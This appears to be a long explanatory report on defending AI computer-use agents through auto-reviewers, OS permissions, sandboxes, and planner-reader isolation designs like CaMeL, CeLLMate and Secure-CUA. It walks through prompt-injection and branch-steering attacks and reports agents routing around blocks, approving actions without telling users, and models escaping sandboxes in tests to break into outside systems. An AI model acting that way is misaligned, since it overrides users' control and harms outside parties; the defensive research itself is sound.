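The best argument for auto-reviewers is that fatigue doesn't affect them. Anthropic's reviewer blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. In the tester study, people caught only six commands that the reviewer had allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

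Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The harm ratings also came from another AI model.

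The main argument against automatic review is that the reviewer lacks information the user hasn't written down. It can detect that an email would send a home address to a stranger, but not whether the user has already agreed to this by phone. Users who no longer approve every action themselves also lose the chance to object to a bad decision, and may learn of it only from its consequences.

Users also lose some say over the rules. Anthropic lets them adjust what auto mode blocks, but Michael and Roesner (2026) found in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved actions itself under the "Needs approval" setting, without telling the user. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after an action is blocked, which could be a safer method or a way around the rule. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 of the 16 participants said they would use auto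 mode only for low-stakes tasks.

In late October 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, although its published comparison with human review covers only Claude Code. Replacing most approval requests seems justified for agents that work through commands, because people review those requests so poorly, but there isn't yet enough evidence to justify it for agents that click. Both kinds of agent should still ask the user before payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Anthropic also recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

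Asking people about only the doubtful actions doesn't necessarily make them stricter. One group in Yan's study had an auto-reviewer that allowed eight routine actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the request. People in that group approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than people who had to decide on all 18 actions.

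## How can permissions and sandboxes limit what the agent touches?

Permissions and sandboxes can keep an agent away from files, programs and accounts that its task doesn't need, and they keep working after a prompt injection has taken over the model. They do much less to prevent misuse of the access the task needs. An agent with permission to send mail can send the wrong message, and the controls that Apple and Microsoft are building don't distinguish one message from another. Research systems can set finer limits, such as one day of a calendar or a single purchase under $50, but only where someone has written down what each part of an application does.

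### The new permissions in macOS 27.3

On October 2, 2026, Apple said it would make Full Disk Access harder to grant. This permission gives an app access to nearly every file on a Mac. Apple expects the risks of such access to "grow substantially" as agents become more autonomous, according to *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps* (Lung, 2026). In the announcement, Apple didn't say when the change would take effect or how the controls would work.

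The details came on November 16 with the second beta of macOS 27.3. The update had not shipped by December 6, when Levytam (2026) described the third beta in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*. In *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*, TecnoAndroid expects the final version in December, so some details may still change.

macOS 27.3 splits the permission to control other programs into two settings. Apple called this permission Accessibility for years, then renamed it Device Control and Data Access in macOS 27. In version 27.2, a single switch let an app send email, edit contacts, monitor the keyboard and control any other app, according to Apple's description, which Hackett (2026) quotes in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*. In version 27.3, the new Accessibility setting is only for assistive technologies such as screen readers. An agent needs the other setting,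 System & App Protection Override, where the user can choose which programs the agent may control. For example, a user could allow Mail but not Messages.

Users can also make an app ask each time it needs access. A new indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* reports that early testers were annoyed because they couldn't dismiss the indicator, even for tools that only arrange windows. If a window-arranging tool keeps the indicator on all day, its user probably won't notice when an agent triggers it too.

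Granting an app Full Disk Access takes much more effort in the second beta of macOS 27.3. The default button, "Choose Folders", limits the app to the folders the user picks. To grant everything, the user has to choose "Bypass System Protections", click a red OK button for each type of data, turn on the permission, enter a password and confirm again (Tsai, 2026, *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*). The warnings state that the app can "Read, Change, Delete and Export all your Data", according to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*.

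The third beta makes the warnings more specific. When an app asks for access to the folder that holds the user's mail or messages, the prompt shows how many items the folder contains and how old the oldest one is, according to Pplware's *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app*. It also includes a warning that the app will be able to read future messages. If Jason Aten had seen a count of his messages before Muse read any, he and Meta might not disagree about whether he had agreed to give it access.

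All of this applies only to new requests. An app that already has Full Disk Access keeps it, so a user who approved an agent in September won't see the new screens unless the agent asks for something else. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* notes that such users have to review their old settings themselves. The update will protect early adopters least, and they include many of the people most exposed to agents.

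### Complaints about the new design

Tsai, a Mac software developer, would like a read-only option. Without one, an agent that only needs to search a folder can also change or delete what it finds there. Apps also can't declare to the system which folders they need or detect which ones the user has allowed. The developer has to tell the user which folders the app needs, and the user has to find them in System Settings.

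According to ifun.de's *macOS 27.3*, the developer Wojciech Kulik counted nine clicks to let an app control other programs. He also objects that the warnings mix what the permission grants with what a malicious app might do with it. Apple's description of the old switch included screen recording, but he argues that the permission doesn't by itself allow it. Apple may be counting what an app could do indirectly by operating other programs.

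Nine clicks once per app shouldn't tire people the way a request every minute does. But someone who has just installed an agent wants it to work and may click through any number of warnings. A window-arranging tool and an AI agent also get the same alarming screen, so it doesn't help users tell them apart. The choice of programs and folders is therefore likely to protect people more than the warnings. The Apple commentator John Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, thinks the changes give users more control over their Macs.

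The choice of programs is coarse, though, because macOS counts a web browser as one program, however many websites it is logged in to.

### Separate accounts, access profiles and virtual machines

In Windows 11, Microsoft plans to give an agent its own account rather than restrict it inside the user's account. Shivam reports that the agent's account gets only the files and other resources that the user explicitly shares. The agent would also work in a separate workspace, which limits its view of the user's desktop. Microsoft is similarly restricting some of the tools an agent calls, so that they can't give the agent access its account lacks. As of October 2026, these controls were still in development.

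Running the agent in a separate user account limits its ambient authority, because the user's browser keeps its login cookies in the user's own account and the agent starts without them. But as with a separate computer, the agent can use any online account that the user signs it in to.

OpenClaw leaves more of the choice to its user. Its Read-only profile lets the agent see the screen, Standard adds running commands and editing files, and Full access adds the camera, location and browser control. Users can also change individual settings, such as making the agent ask before every screen capture. The order of the profiles is a poor guide to risk, because even without browser control, an agent on Standard can upload a file by running a command, unless something else blocks it.

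OpenClaw runs its agent in Windows Subsystem for Linux, which lets Linux software run on Windows. By default, the subsystem gives that software access to the Windows drives, so it doesn't isolate the user's files unless someone changes the setting.

A virtual machine is a stronger barrier. It imitates a whole computer in software, with its own disk and operating system, so an agent inside it can't open files on the main system unless the user shares a folder. If the agent deletes something important, the user can restore an earlier copy of the machine. But restoring it can't recall a message that was already sent, such as the one that gave a buyer Matt Robb's home address.

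| Control | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| macOS limit to chosen programs | Operating Messages if the user chose only Mail | Anything the agent does in Mail |
| macOS limit to chosen folders | Reading other protected folders | Changing or deleting files in the chosen ones |
| Separate Windows account | Opening the user's files and active programs uninvited | Misuse of whatever the user shares |
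| OpenClaw's Read-only profile | Running commands and editing files | Seeing private messages on the screen |
| Virtual machine | Reading or damaging files on the main system | Misuse of its network connection and of accounts signed in inside it |

Sandboxes can also fail. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's models exploited a vulnerability to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that Claude models had entered other organizations' systems through an internet connection that testers hadn't intended to provide. According to Help Net Security, both companies had switched off some of the safeguards their products use. These were also tests of hacking skill, and an agent filing expenses is much less likely to look for a way out. But an unintended connection is an ordinary setup mistake, and a home user is more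 likely to make it than a laboratory.

### From a user's wish to an enforced rule

Operating systems set limits for each app, but what an agent should be able to reach depends on its task. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* surveys 21 systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and compares how each system handles three stages. Most of the systems are research proposals from 2024 to 2026.

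| Stage | What happens | Range of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Someone states the limits | Plain language, fixed choices such as Always or Never, structured rules, program code |
| Derivation | Software turns the statement into an internal rule | A model predicts or translates it, ordinary code translates it, or the user's own rule applies unchanged |
| Enforcement | Something checks each action against the rule | Another AI model, ordinary code, or the user |

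A system can translate a user's request into a rule correctly but enforce the rule poorly, or the reverse. Suppose a user types "only look at Friday" and a model correctly turns this into a precise rule about dates. If another model then decides whether each action complies, a misleading web page might still cause it to allow an exception. Ordinary code isn't vulnerable to this, but it will enforce the wrong date if the first model misread the request.

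Michael and Roesner identify three aims in the research. Twelve of the systems reduce the effort of setting permissions. Eleven express rules in a formal notation precise enough for software to analyze. Twelve enforce rules deterministically, so the same action under the same rule always gets the same decision. Many systems achieve two of these aims, but none fully achieves all three. Michael and Roesner think such a system is feasible because existing systems already combine the aims in pairs.

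They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. Most either constantly asked the user for permission or let an AI model decide with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that its permissions covered and offered no way to grant it in advance. Its agent mode had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode needed approval to do the same. Agent mode works in a remote browser, which protected the user's computer but not their mailbox.

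Commercial agents were better at letting users change their minds about permissions, which only six of the research systems clearly allow. Even so, Cowork users couldn't withdraw a session's access to a folder from within the app, and an old session still had that access when reopened. The products have changed since then, and the researchers couldn't inspect their code, so these findings describe how the agents behaved that spring.

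### AC4A attaches permissions to resources

Tool calls are easier to restrict than clicks. Progent, one of the systems in the survey, lets developers write rules that allow a tool, forbid it or allow it under a condition, such as using the email tool only for certain recipients. Ordinary code checks every call. But *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) points out that each rule applies to only one tool. If the agent can reach the same mailbox another way, the email tool's rule doesn't restrict it there.

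Sharma and Grossman's own system, AC4A, attaches the permission to the thing it protects. Each permission combines a resource with an action. For a user who wants dinner on Friday, December 11, and asks the agent to check that evening first, it would be:

Year(2026)::Month(December)::Day(11), read

The parts run from general to specific, like folders on a disk, so permission for December would include the 11th. "Read" covers looking, "create" covers adding something new, and "write" covers changing or deleting what is already there. A call to the calendar then passes through these steps:

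1. AC4A intercepts the call before the calendar receives it.
2. A function supplied by the calendar's developer works out which permissions the call needs.
3. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted for the same action.
4. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. Otherwise AC4A blocks it and shows the user what is missing.

If the agent asks for both Friday and Saturday, Saturday remains after the subtraction, so AC4A blocks the call. The agent might also find that Friday evening is taken and decide to delete the other appointment to make room. Deleting needs write permission, which the user never granted, so AC4A would block the deletion whether the agent had misunderstood the request or an attacker had hijacked it.

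For a browser agent, AC4A applies the same permissions to the page. A configuration file links parts of the page to resources and actions, such as the calendar grid to reading and the Save button to writing. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box over every part the agent lacks permission for, and it checks again whenever the page changes. The boxes also keep private details out of the screenshots, which blocking clicks alone can't do.

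Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June 2026, the agent could see June but not July, and it couldn't add an event. It could search for flights but not book one until the user allowed that particular flight, and it still couldn't read the credit card. The requests were chosen to test the boundaries, so the demonstrations show that the mechanism works but not how often it would interrupt real tasks.

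AC4A leaves visible anything that the configuration file doesn't mention. This is practical because most of a page is logos and menus, but an element that someone forgets to list stays exposed. Permissions also last until the user removes them. If the user lets the agent move one appointment on Friday, the agent can later use the same permission to delete another. AC4A can't yet express a limit such as "purchases under $200" without treating those purchases as a separate resource.

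The user also has to choose what happens when the agent is blocked. The agent can ask for the missing permission, look for a way around the block, or have a model propose a permission for the user to approve. A model can also grant the permission by itself, but the researchers say this provides no security beyond leaving a log. Michael and Roesner regard AC4A and PRUDENTIA as the two systems closest to meeting all three aims, though PRUDENTIA relies too heavily on asking the user. AC4A lacks a full formal definition, and they don't count its enforcement as deterministic because the functions that developers supply could call an AI model.

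### CeLLMate checks what the browser sends

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the requests that the browser sends to a website's server. The browser has to send one whenever a click has a lasting effect, such as placing an order, and the request usually identifies the operation much more clearly than the click does. On the code-sharing site GitLab, for instance, adding a login key sends a particular kind of request to a particular address, whichever button the agent pressed.

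CeLLMate, a browser extension, needs a list of these requests and their meanings, called an agent sitemap. The researchers expect each website's developers to publish one. The developers, or someone else the user trusts, also write policies that allow an action, forbid it or allow it under a condition. One example policy lets the agent place an Amazon order if the total is at most $50. A counter can limit the agent to one order, because otherwise it could buy two carts at $49 each.

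When the user describes a task, a language model picks the policies that the task needs. The model receives only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so a malicious web page can't influence the choice. The user then reviews the policies and can correct a value, such as the spending limit. They approve the limits once, much as they would approve a plan, instead of approving each click. The extension then checks every request from the agent's browser session until the task is done.

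To test the blocking, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that tried to carry out attackers' goals on GitLab directly, such as deleting projects and stealing access tokens. The scripts acted as a completely hijacked agent might, so the test didn't depend on an agent falling for an attack. The active policies allowed only reading and writing issues, which are GitLab's discussion threads about bugs and tasks. CeLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. Every goal required something the policies forbade, so the result is evidence that CeLLMate enforces its policies, but it doesn't show whether users will get the right policies.

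A separate test measured whether models chose the right policies. Claude Opus 4.5 chose exactly the right set for 148 of 149 shopping tasks, and GPT-5.1 did so for 144. Tasks with a specific value, such as a price limit, were harder. Opus got both the policies and the values right in 31 of 32 such tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 26. In one error, the user wanted to add a sofa under $300 to a wish list, but the model gave the agent permission to add it to the shopping cart. The researchers had rewritten the tasks to state their limits clearly, so everyday requests would probably produce more errors.

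The extension adds little delay. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a 100-entry sitemap and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries. An agent's model calls usually take longer than the added time.

### A policy for "book a table for Friday"

CeLLMate would grant no permissions for "book a table for Friday", because the request doesn't name a website. Suppose the user names a reservation site and adds that the table is for two. The policy below is modeled on the Amazon example but uses an imaginary reservation site.

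| What the browser tries to send | Meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a restaurant's page | View restaurant | Allow |
| A search for free tables | Search tables | Allow |
| A completed booking form | Book table | Allow once, if the date is December 11, the party is two and there is no deposit |
| A cancellation | Cancel booking | Block |
| A new email address for the account | Change account | Block |
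| Anything to the user's webmail | Outside the task | Block |

While comparing restaurants, the agent reads a review that contains an instruction to open the user's mail and forward the latest bank statement. If the injection works, the agent clicks a bookmark for the mail site or types its address. The extension blocks the browser's request because the policy allows only the reservation site, so the agent never reaches the inbox, although it is still under the attacker's control.

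Blocking the click would have been much harder. When Meng and colleagues tried to stop an agent from going directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. An extension that checks requests doesn't need to anticipate such detours, since every route ends in a request to the same site.

The policy also allows some harm. The injected review could lead the agent to book a worse restaurant, because the policy doesn't specify which one the user wants. Many booking forms have a box for special requests, and a hijacked agent could fill it with personal details from earlier in the task. A rule that the box must stay empty would prevent this, but it would also stop an agent that hasn't been hijacked from mentioning a nut allergy. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that permissions can't prevent the misuse of an action they allow. To prevent that, a system has to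 track where the agent's information came from, which is the purpose of designs that isolate untrusted content.

### How much access can a task-based limit remove?

Setting permissions by hand for each task would take companies far too long, so many give an agent every permission its department might need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests whether a small model can read a task description and grant only the permissions that task requires.

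The data consists of 600 office tasks at an invented company, each labeled with which of 15 permissions it needs. Each permission is weighted by risk, from 1 point to 3 for the riskiest, such as reading a database, and the weights total 31 points. An agent that can only read a database therefore has 28 of the 31 points removed, or about 90%.

Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted access. Together with the model, these limits removed 84.4%. Much of the access that suits an agent's department is therefore unnecessary for its task. The model has only 355 million parameters, so a company can run it on its own computers.

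But on 21 of the 100 test tasks, the model withheld at least one permission that the task needed. The 84.4% figure includes those mistakes as reductions, so it overstates the useful reduction. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should make this mistake on fewer than 10% of tasks, and the model didn't meet that standard. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld a needed permission on 11% of tasks at its main setting but granted more unnecessary access. Neither model met the full standard at any setting Noyan tried.

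If the agent can ask the user for what is missing, a 21% failure rate means about one interruption every five tasks, far fewer than if the user had to approve every step. If the agent stops instead, about one task in five fails, and an annoyed employer may go back to granting everything. An attacker who can alter the task description can also get the model to grant too much. The results come from permissions such as reading a database or sending external email, which are much easier to name than the effect of a click.

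### How can a rule apply to a click?

Enforcing any such rule requires knowing what the agent is about to do, but click(640, 400) gives only a screen position, so clicks are a poor basis for rules. AC4A, CeLLMate and the operating systems instead apply their rules at points where software can recognize more about the action.

| Where the rule applies | What it can recognize | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
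| Network | An order, or the deletion of a project | Changes to local files, and harmful text in a permitted message |
| Page | A Save button, or June's calendar | Elements that the configuration doesn't list |
| Operating system | A program, a folder or a user account | What the agent does inside a permitted program |

Checking network requests also helps when an attacker diverts a click. If a lookalike button makes the agent cancel a booking, the agent's plan still looks harmless, but the extension blocks the cancellation request. The protection is weaker when a policy needs information that the request leaves out. Amazon's order request doesn't include the total, so CeLLMate reads it from the page, which can briefly show the old total after the agent changes the quantity. The researchers slow the agent down to reduce this risk.

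CeLLMate can't interpret the updates that some websites send over WebSockets, which are connections that stay open and often carry data in a format only that website uses. It also allows requests to some outside servers that a website needs, such as those that supply pictures. EchoLeak got data out of Microsoft's assistant through an approved service of this kind, so a list of trusted servers has to exclude any that forwards requests elsewhere.

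These systems still depend on someone writing down what each request or page element means. Meng and colleagues compare this work to writing documentation for an API. They think websites will do it because websites already publish similar security rules and want to protect their customers. The incentive is weaker for a company that doesn't want agents on its site, as Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta suggest. Meng and colleagues also doubt that websites will soon offer agents direct connections, noting that it took about two decades for most websites to adopt encrypted connections. Agent sitemaps could spread just as slowly.

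AC4A doesn't require websites to cooperate. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working configuration file for Outlook's calendar without help from Microsoft, and volunteers could do the same for other popular sites. But when a site changes its layout, its configuration file can block legitimate work or stop protecting something, which the researchers consider their system's most serious practical limitation. A language model could perhaps keep the files up to date, but any mistakes it made would end up in the rules.

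Desktop programs are the hardest to restrict, because many of their actions send nothing over a network and have no web page to annotate. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row in a purchase-order workbook that its task required it to edit. A folder permission, a separate account and a virtual machine would all have allowed that change, because the operating system checks only whether the program is allowed to save the file.

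## Can an agent be built so that untrusted content cannot steer it?

To a large extent, an agent can be built so that untrusted content can't steer it. Researchers have built agents in which a hostile review or email can't add a step or change where the agent clicks, as long as the software has correctly labeled that text as untrusted. The text can still give the agent false information. Secure-CUA, one such design for websites, completed almost as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent but took about three times as long. A design that also covers desktop programs completed only about half to two-thirds as many ordinary tasks as its unprotected counterpart.

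### A planner that doesn't read and a reader that can't act

Training and filters make an agent less likely to obey an injection, but they work less well against more skilled attackers. The alternative is to keep untrusted content away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. The software developer Simon Willison described the basic arrangement in 2023. A planner model receives the user's request and chooses the actions, but never receives untrusted content. A separate reader model processes that content and answers questions about it, but has no tools and can't choose an action.

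Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the date of the meeting in Alice's latest email. The planner writes three steps: open the email, have the reader extract the date, and send the date to Bob. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the reader may follow it, but the software accepts only a date from the reader, so the worst result is that Bob gets the wrong date.

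CaMeL, from 2025, has its planner write the steps as a program before the agent opens anything. Fides, from the same year, plans one step at a time and hides the reader's findings from the planner. Both are for agents that call tools through APIs, where it is fairly easy to plan without seeing the content. For example, the planner can learn what an email tool does and what it needs from the tool's description, without seeing any email. In AgentDojo, a test environment for such agents, the average CaMeL plan has about 52 lines of code and five tool calls.

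A planner for a computer-use agent has no such description of the screen. It lacks details such as whether the browser is open, whether a cookie notice covers the page, and where the button is. An ordinary agent gets these details by reading the screen before each step, and each reading can bring in an attacker's text.

### CaMeL for computer use writes the whole plan first

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (January 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that read screens. The planner gets the user's request but no screenshot. It writes one complete program, with a branch for each situation it predicts, and can't revise the program afterward.

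The program works in a repeated pattern of observing, verifying and acting. If the user wants this month's weather forecast for Manchester, one round might go like this:

1. Observe: the reader describes what is on the screen.
2. Verify: another isolated model call compares that description with a guess the planner wrote beforehand, such as "a weather website is open". It answers that the guess is right, wrong or uncertain.
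3. Act: if the guess is right, the program asks the reader where the search box is and clicks there. If not, it takes another branch and opens a website first.

Foerster and colleagues compared these plans with CaMeL's plans for API tools and with screen plans from a planner that had no instructions to work this way.

| Average per plan | API tools | Screen, basic instructions | Screen, observe-verify-act |
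|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of each long plan consists of fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt, but they are still useful. On 60 OSWorld tasks, with three attempts at each, the basic version completed 11 and the longer plans completed 35.

The paper's headline result is that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working unprotected with a limit of 15 steps, solved 109 of the OSWorld tasks that a script can check. With the planner in charge and Claude as the reader, the agent solved 31 of those 109 tasks (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts. The 57% therefore assumes that someone can tell which of the five attempts worked, which a user can't always do, especially if a failed attempt has already sent something.

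The paper also reports a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, but that figure compares three protected attempts with one unprotected attempt. On its first attempt, the protected version solved 51 of 339 tasks, fewer than the 60 solved by the unprotected version.

Success depended mostly on the planner. The agent solved 12 of 17 test tasks with GPT-5 as planner, and between 4 and 10 with each of eight other models. These planners are now old, and a stronger one would presumably foresee more. But no planner can write out steps in advance if they appear only in the untrusted content, as when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email.

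### Control-flow integrity and branch steering

Control-flow integrity guarantees that untrusted content cannot add to or reorder the steps the agent's plan allows. CaMeL for computer use provides this guarantee because the program is complete before the model that reads the screen receives any content. If the user wants a restaurant table for Friday and the program has no line that opens the mail, an instruction in a restaurant review cannot make the agent open it.

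But the program has about forty branches, and the reader's answers decide which ones run. In branch steering, deceptive content leads the reader to give a false answer, so the program takes a bad but permitted branch. For example, if the plan is to book a second restaurant when the first has no table, a false "no table" answer sends the booking to the competitor, even though the agent has followed its plan exactly.

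How much harm a false answer can do depends on what the plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues estimate that a single false answer may be enough to send an agent to the wrong website. Diverting money requires a plan that already includes a payment, and at least two false answers that fit together. The researchers also tested two ways of catching false answers. Checking answers against the page's structure caught the attack in six of ten trials, but wrongly stopped four of 17 ordinary tasks. Having other models check the answers caught it in five of ten trials and wrongly stopped three of the 17 tasks.

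*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested these attacks on a benchmark of 101 tasks. They succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a plain planner-reader design, so separating the two models gave very little protection.

The proposed remedy, COBRA, has the planner set limits for each branch before the reader looks at anything. The limits cover which websites the branch may contact, which tools it may call and, where a description of the site's operations exists, which values it may send. Ordinary code then checks the agent's web requests and tool calls, using a modified version of CeLLMate. In the restaurant task, the second branch could allow a booking only at the fallback restaurant the user named. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the plain planner-reader's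 performance on ordinary tasks.

Zingrillo and colleagues count an attack as successful when an action breaks the limits in force at that moment, so the zero shows only that COBRA enforces its limits. A false "no table" message can still steer the agent from one restaurant to the other if both are within the limits. The 97% is relative to a planner-reader agent, which completes fewer tasks than an unprotected one in other researchers' tests. COBRA also can't check an effect that involves neither a web request nor a tool call, such as deleting a local file through the desktop.

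### Secure-CUA covers the screen and plans one action

CaMeL for computer use has another gap. Its planner never sees the screen, but the model that locates each button does. Choudhary and colleagues tested this with a plan to upvote a particular forum post. In four of five runs, their attack made the agent click the downvote button on a different post. The program and the branch it took were unchanged, so control-flow integrity held even though the agent clicked the wrong button.

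Secure-CUA, which they published in October 2026, addresses both problems by covering the untrusted parts of the screen. The planner can then look at the screen before every step, as an ordinary agent does. Suppose the store owner wants the review copied into the Description field, but the review contains an instruction to paste it into the Title field instead.

1. A browser extension covers the review and a nearby advertisement with numbered boxes. Each box has a tag giving the kind of element and roughly how long its text is, but not the text itself.
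2. The planner looks at the covered screen and writes a small program that produces only the next action.
3. Software checks the program and starts it. An isolated reader then gets the box that the program asks about, the question and the type of answer required. It doesn't get the user's task or any earlier messages.
4. The reader returns the review, which the software stores under a reference. The program can pass this reference along, but the planner never sees the words behind it.
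5. A grounding model receives the instruction to type in the Description field, along with the covered screen, and returns a point. It doesn't see the review either.
6. The software checks that the point is in an editable field and that the page hasn't changed. It then clicks, inserts the review, and covers the inserted text in later screenshots.

If the review is in box 7, the whole program can be two lines:

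```
review = query(7, "What is the full text of this review?", str)
emit(Type("Description Field", review))
```

The first line requests text, and the second sets where it goes. The planner writes both before the reader receives the review, so the instruction about the Title field ends up in the Description field as part of the copied text.

Programs can also contain branches. The reader might answer yes or no, give a number or pick from a list, and the program can use that answer to choose between actions the planner has already written. A false answer can still cause the wrong choice, but only among those actions. After each action the planner sees a newly covered screen and writes another program, so it doesn't need many branches to prepare for interruptions such as a cookie notice.

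### Generation integrity and grounding integrity

Choudhary and colleagues define security separately for deciding and for clicking, the two functions called Generate and Ground earlier. Let *T* be the trusted part of the screen and *X* the untrusted part. As before, *U* is the user's instruction and *H* the history. Generation integrity requires that, for every *X* an attacker could produce,

Generate(*U*, *H*, (*T*, *X*)) = Build(*T*, Read(*X*))

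Read is the set of questions the agent may ask about the untrusted content, and Build is the rule for turning the answers into an action. Both depend only on trusted information, and the planner fixes them before *X* is read, so untrusted content can affect the agent's decision only in ways the planner allowed. In the example, Read returns the review's text *v*, and Build always produces Type("Description Field", *v*). An attacker who edits the review can change *v* but not the field it is typed into.

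Grounding integrity concerns what happens to that action, *a*. If *d* is the control that *a* describes, then

Target(Ground(*a*, (*T*, *X*))) = Target(Ground(*a*, *T*)) = *d*

Target means the control that receives the command. The click must land on the control the agent meant, and untrusted content must not change where it lands. The attack on the upvote button broke this rule but not the first one. In Secure-CUA, an advertisement that imitates the Description field can't attract the click, because the grounding model receives only a covered box in its place.

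If both rules hold at every step, they hold for a run of any length, even against an attacker who adapts. The proof assumes that the grounding model finds the right control on the covered screen, that the surrounding software works as intended, and that all attacker-controlled content is labeled "untrusted". The grounding model can still make an ordinary mistake and click Title. The labeling assumption is the weakest, because text wrongly treated as trusted goes straight to the planner.

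### What the 6,000 runs measured

Choudhary and colleagues ran Secure-CUA on 400 WebArena tasks, 100 each from a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and GitLab. They ran each task five times with each of three models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash), for a total of 6,000 runs.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average tokens per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
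| Unprotected | 55.12% | about 375,000 | about 141 s |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 414,000 | 426 s |
| CaMeL for computer use | 13.17% | 182,000 | 408 s |

These runs show that the protection leaves most of the agent's usefulness intact, but they don't test the protection itself because none of them contained an attack. The case for Secure-CUA's security rests on the proof and the claim that the software matches it. Attackers often get in where software differs from its proof, so tests by outsiders would add a lot of evidence.

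Results also varied widely around the average loss of 1.57 percentage points. Gemini did better with the protection on all four sites, by 20.4 points on the shop's administration pages, while Claude Opus 5 lost as much as 13.4 points on one site. The researchers suggest that splitting the work among several models helps on crowded pages. If so, part of Gemini's gain comes from dividing the work, which an unprotected agent could also do.

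CaMeL's 13.17% in the WebArena test and the 57% in its own paper measure different things. The 57% covers five attempts at tasks that the unprotected agent had already solved. In the WebArena test, CaMeL got one plan per run, and the tasks included many that the unprotected agent failed.

Secure-CUA uses only 10.3% more tokens than the unprotected agent, so its main drawback is the extra time it takes. Each step can involve a planner, one or more readers and a grounding model, which mostly have to wait for one another. If the same slowdown applied to the 40-minute jobs that OpenAI reports on OSWorld 2.0, they would take two hours. That may be acceptable for overnight work, but much less so for someone waiting to check out. Choudhary and colleagues expect that asking several questions at once would save some of the time.

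### UCM lets the planner see short answers

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, July 2026) describes a simpler design, UCM. UCM also covers untrusted parts of a web page with labeled boxes and sends questions about them to an isolated reader. But the reader's answer goes back to the planner, which then decides what to do.

To keep instructions from reaching the planner through the reader's answer, UCM restricts the answer's type. The reader can return only yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or one option from a list of up to ten that the planner wrote. If the planner requests a review's star rating, the reader can return 4 but not an instruction to visit a website.

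| Design | What the planner sees | When it commits to a choice | What happens to the reader's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL for computer use | Nothing on the screen | For the whole task, before the first look | The program uses them |
| Secure-CUA | The screen with untrusted parts covered | For one action, before the reader looks | The program uses them, and the planner never sees them |
| UCM | The screen with untrusted parts covered | After each answer | The planner sees them if they are the right type |

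On ten test websites that Nikolić and colleagues built, UCM completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of the tasks cost less with UCM, probably because covering the clutter helped the agent find the right control.

They also tested UCM against strengthened versions of 12 known injections on GitLab. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against the unprotected agent, 8% of the time against an agent with a warning in its instructions, and never against UCM. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, so the 17% is weak evidence of how vulnerable current products are.

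UCM's main weakness in practice is free text. It couldn't copy the store owner's review without help, because a review isn't a number or a date. The user has to approve such text before the planner gets it, which brings back the problem of people approving things they haven't read. This is common, since 47.6% of Secure-CUA's queries to its reader called for free text.

Choudhary and colleagues also object that restricting an answer doesn't restrict its effect, since nothing fixes in advance what UCM's planner will do after a "yes". A false "yes" can do harm in either design. Nikolić and colleagues describe a planner that checks whether each hidden project name is the one the user wants and acts on the first "yes". If an attacker's project gets that "yes", the agent may invite a colleague to the wrong project. Secure-CUA's advantage is that the possible consequences are written down before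 the answer arrives, so software or a careful user could inspect them.

Google has built part of this idea into Chrome's agent. Nikolić and colleagues report that a separate model, isolated from web content, vets each action, and that the browser hides embedded frames that come from sites unrelated to the task. The agent's main model can still read a hostile comment on a site the task needs.

### Who labels an ordinary desktop?

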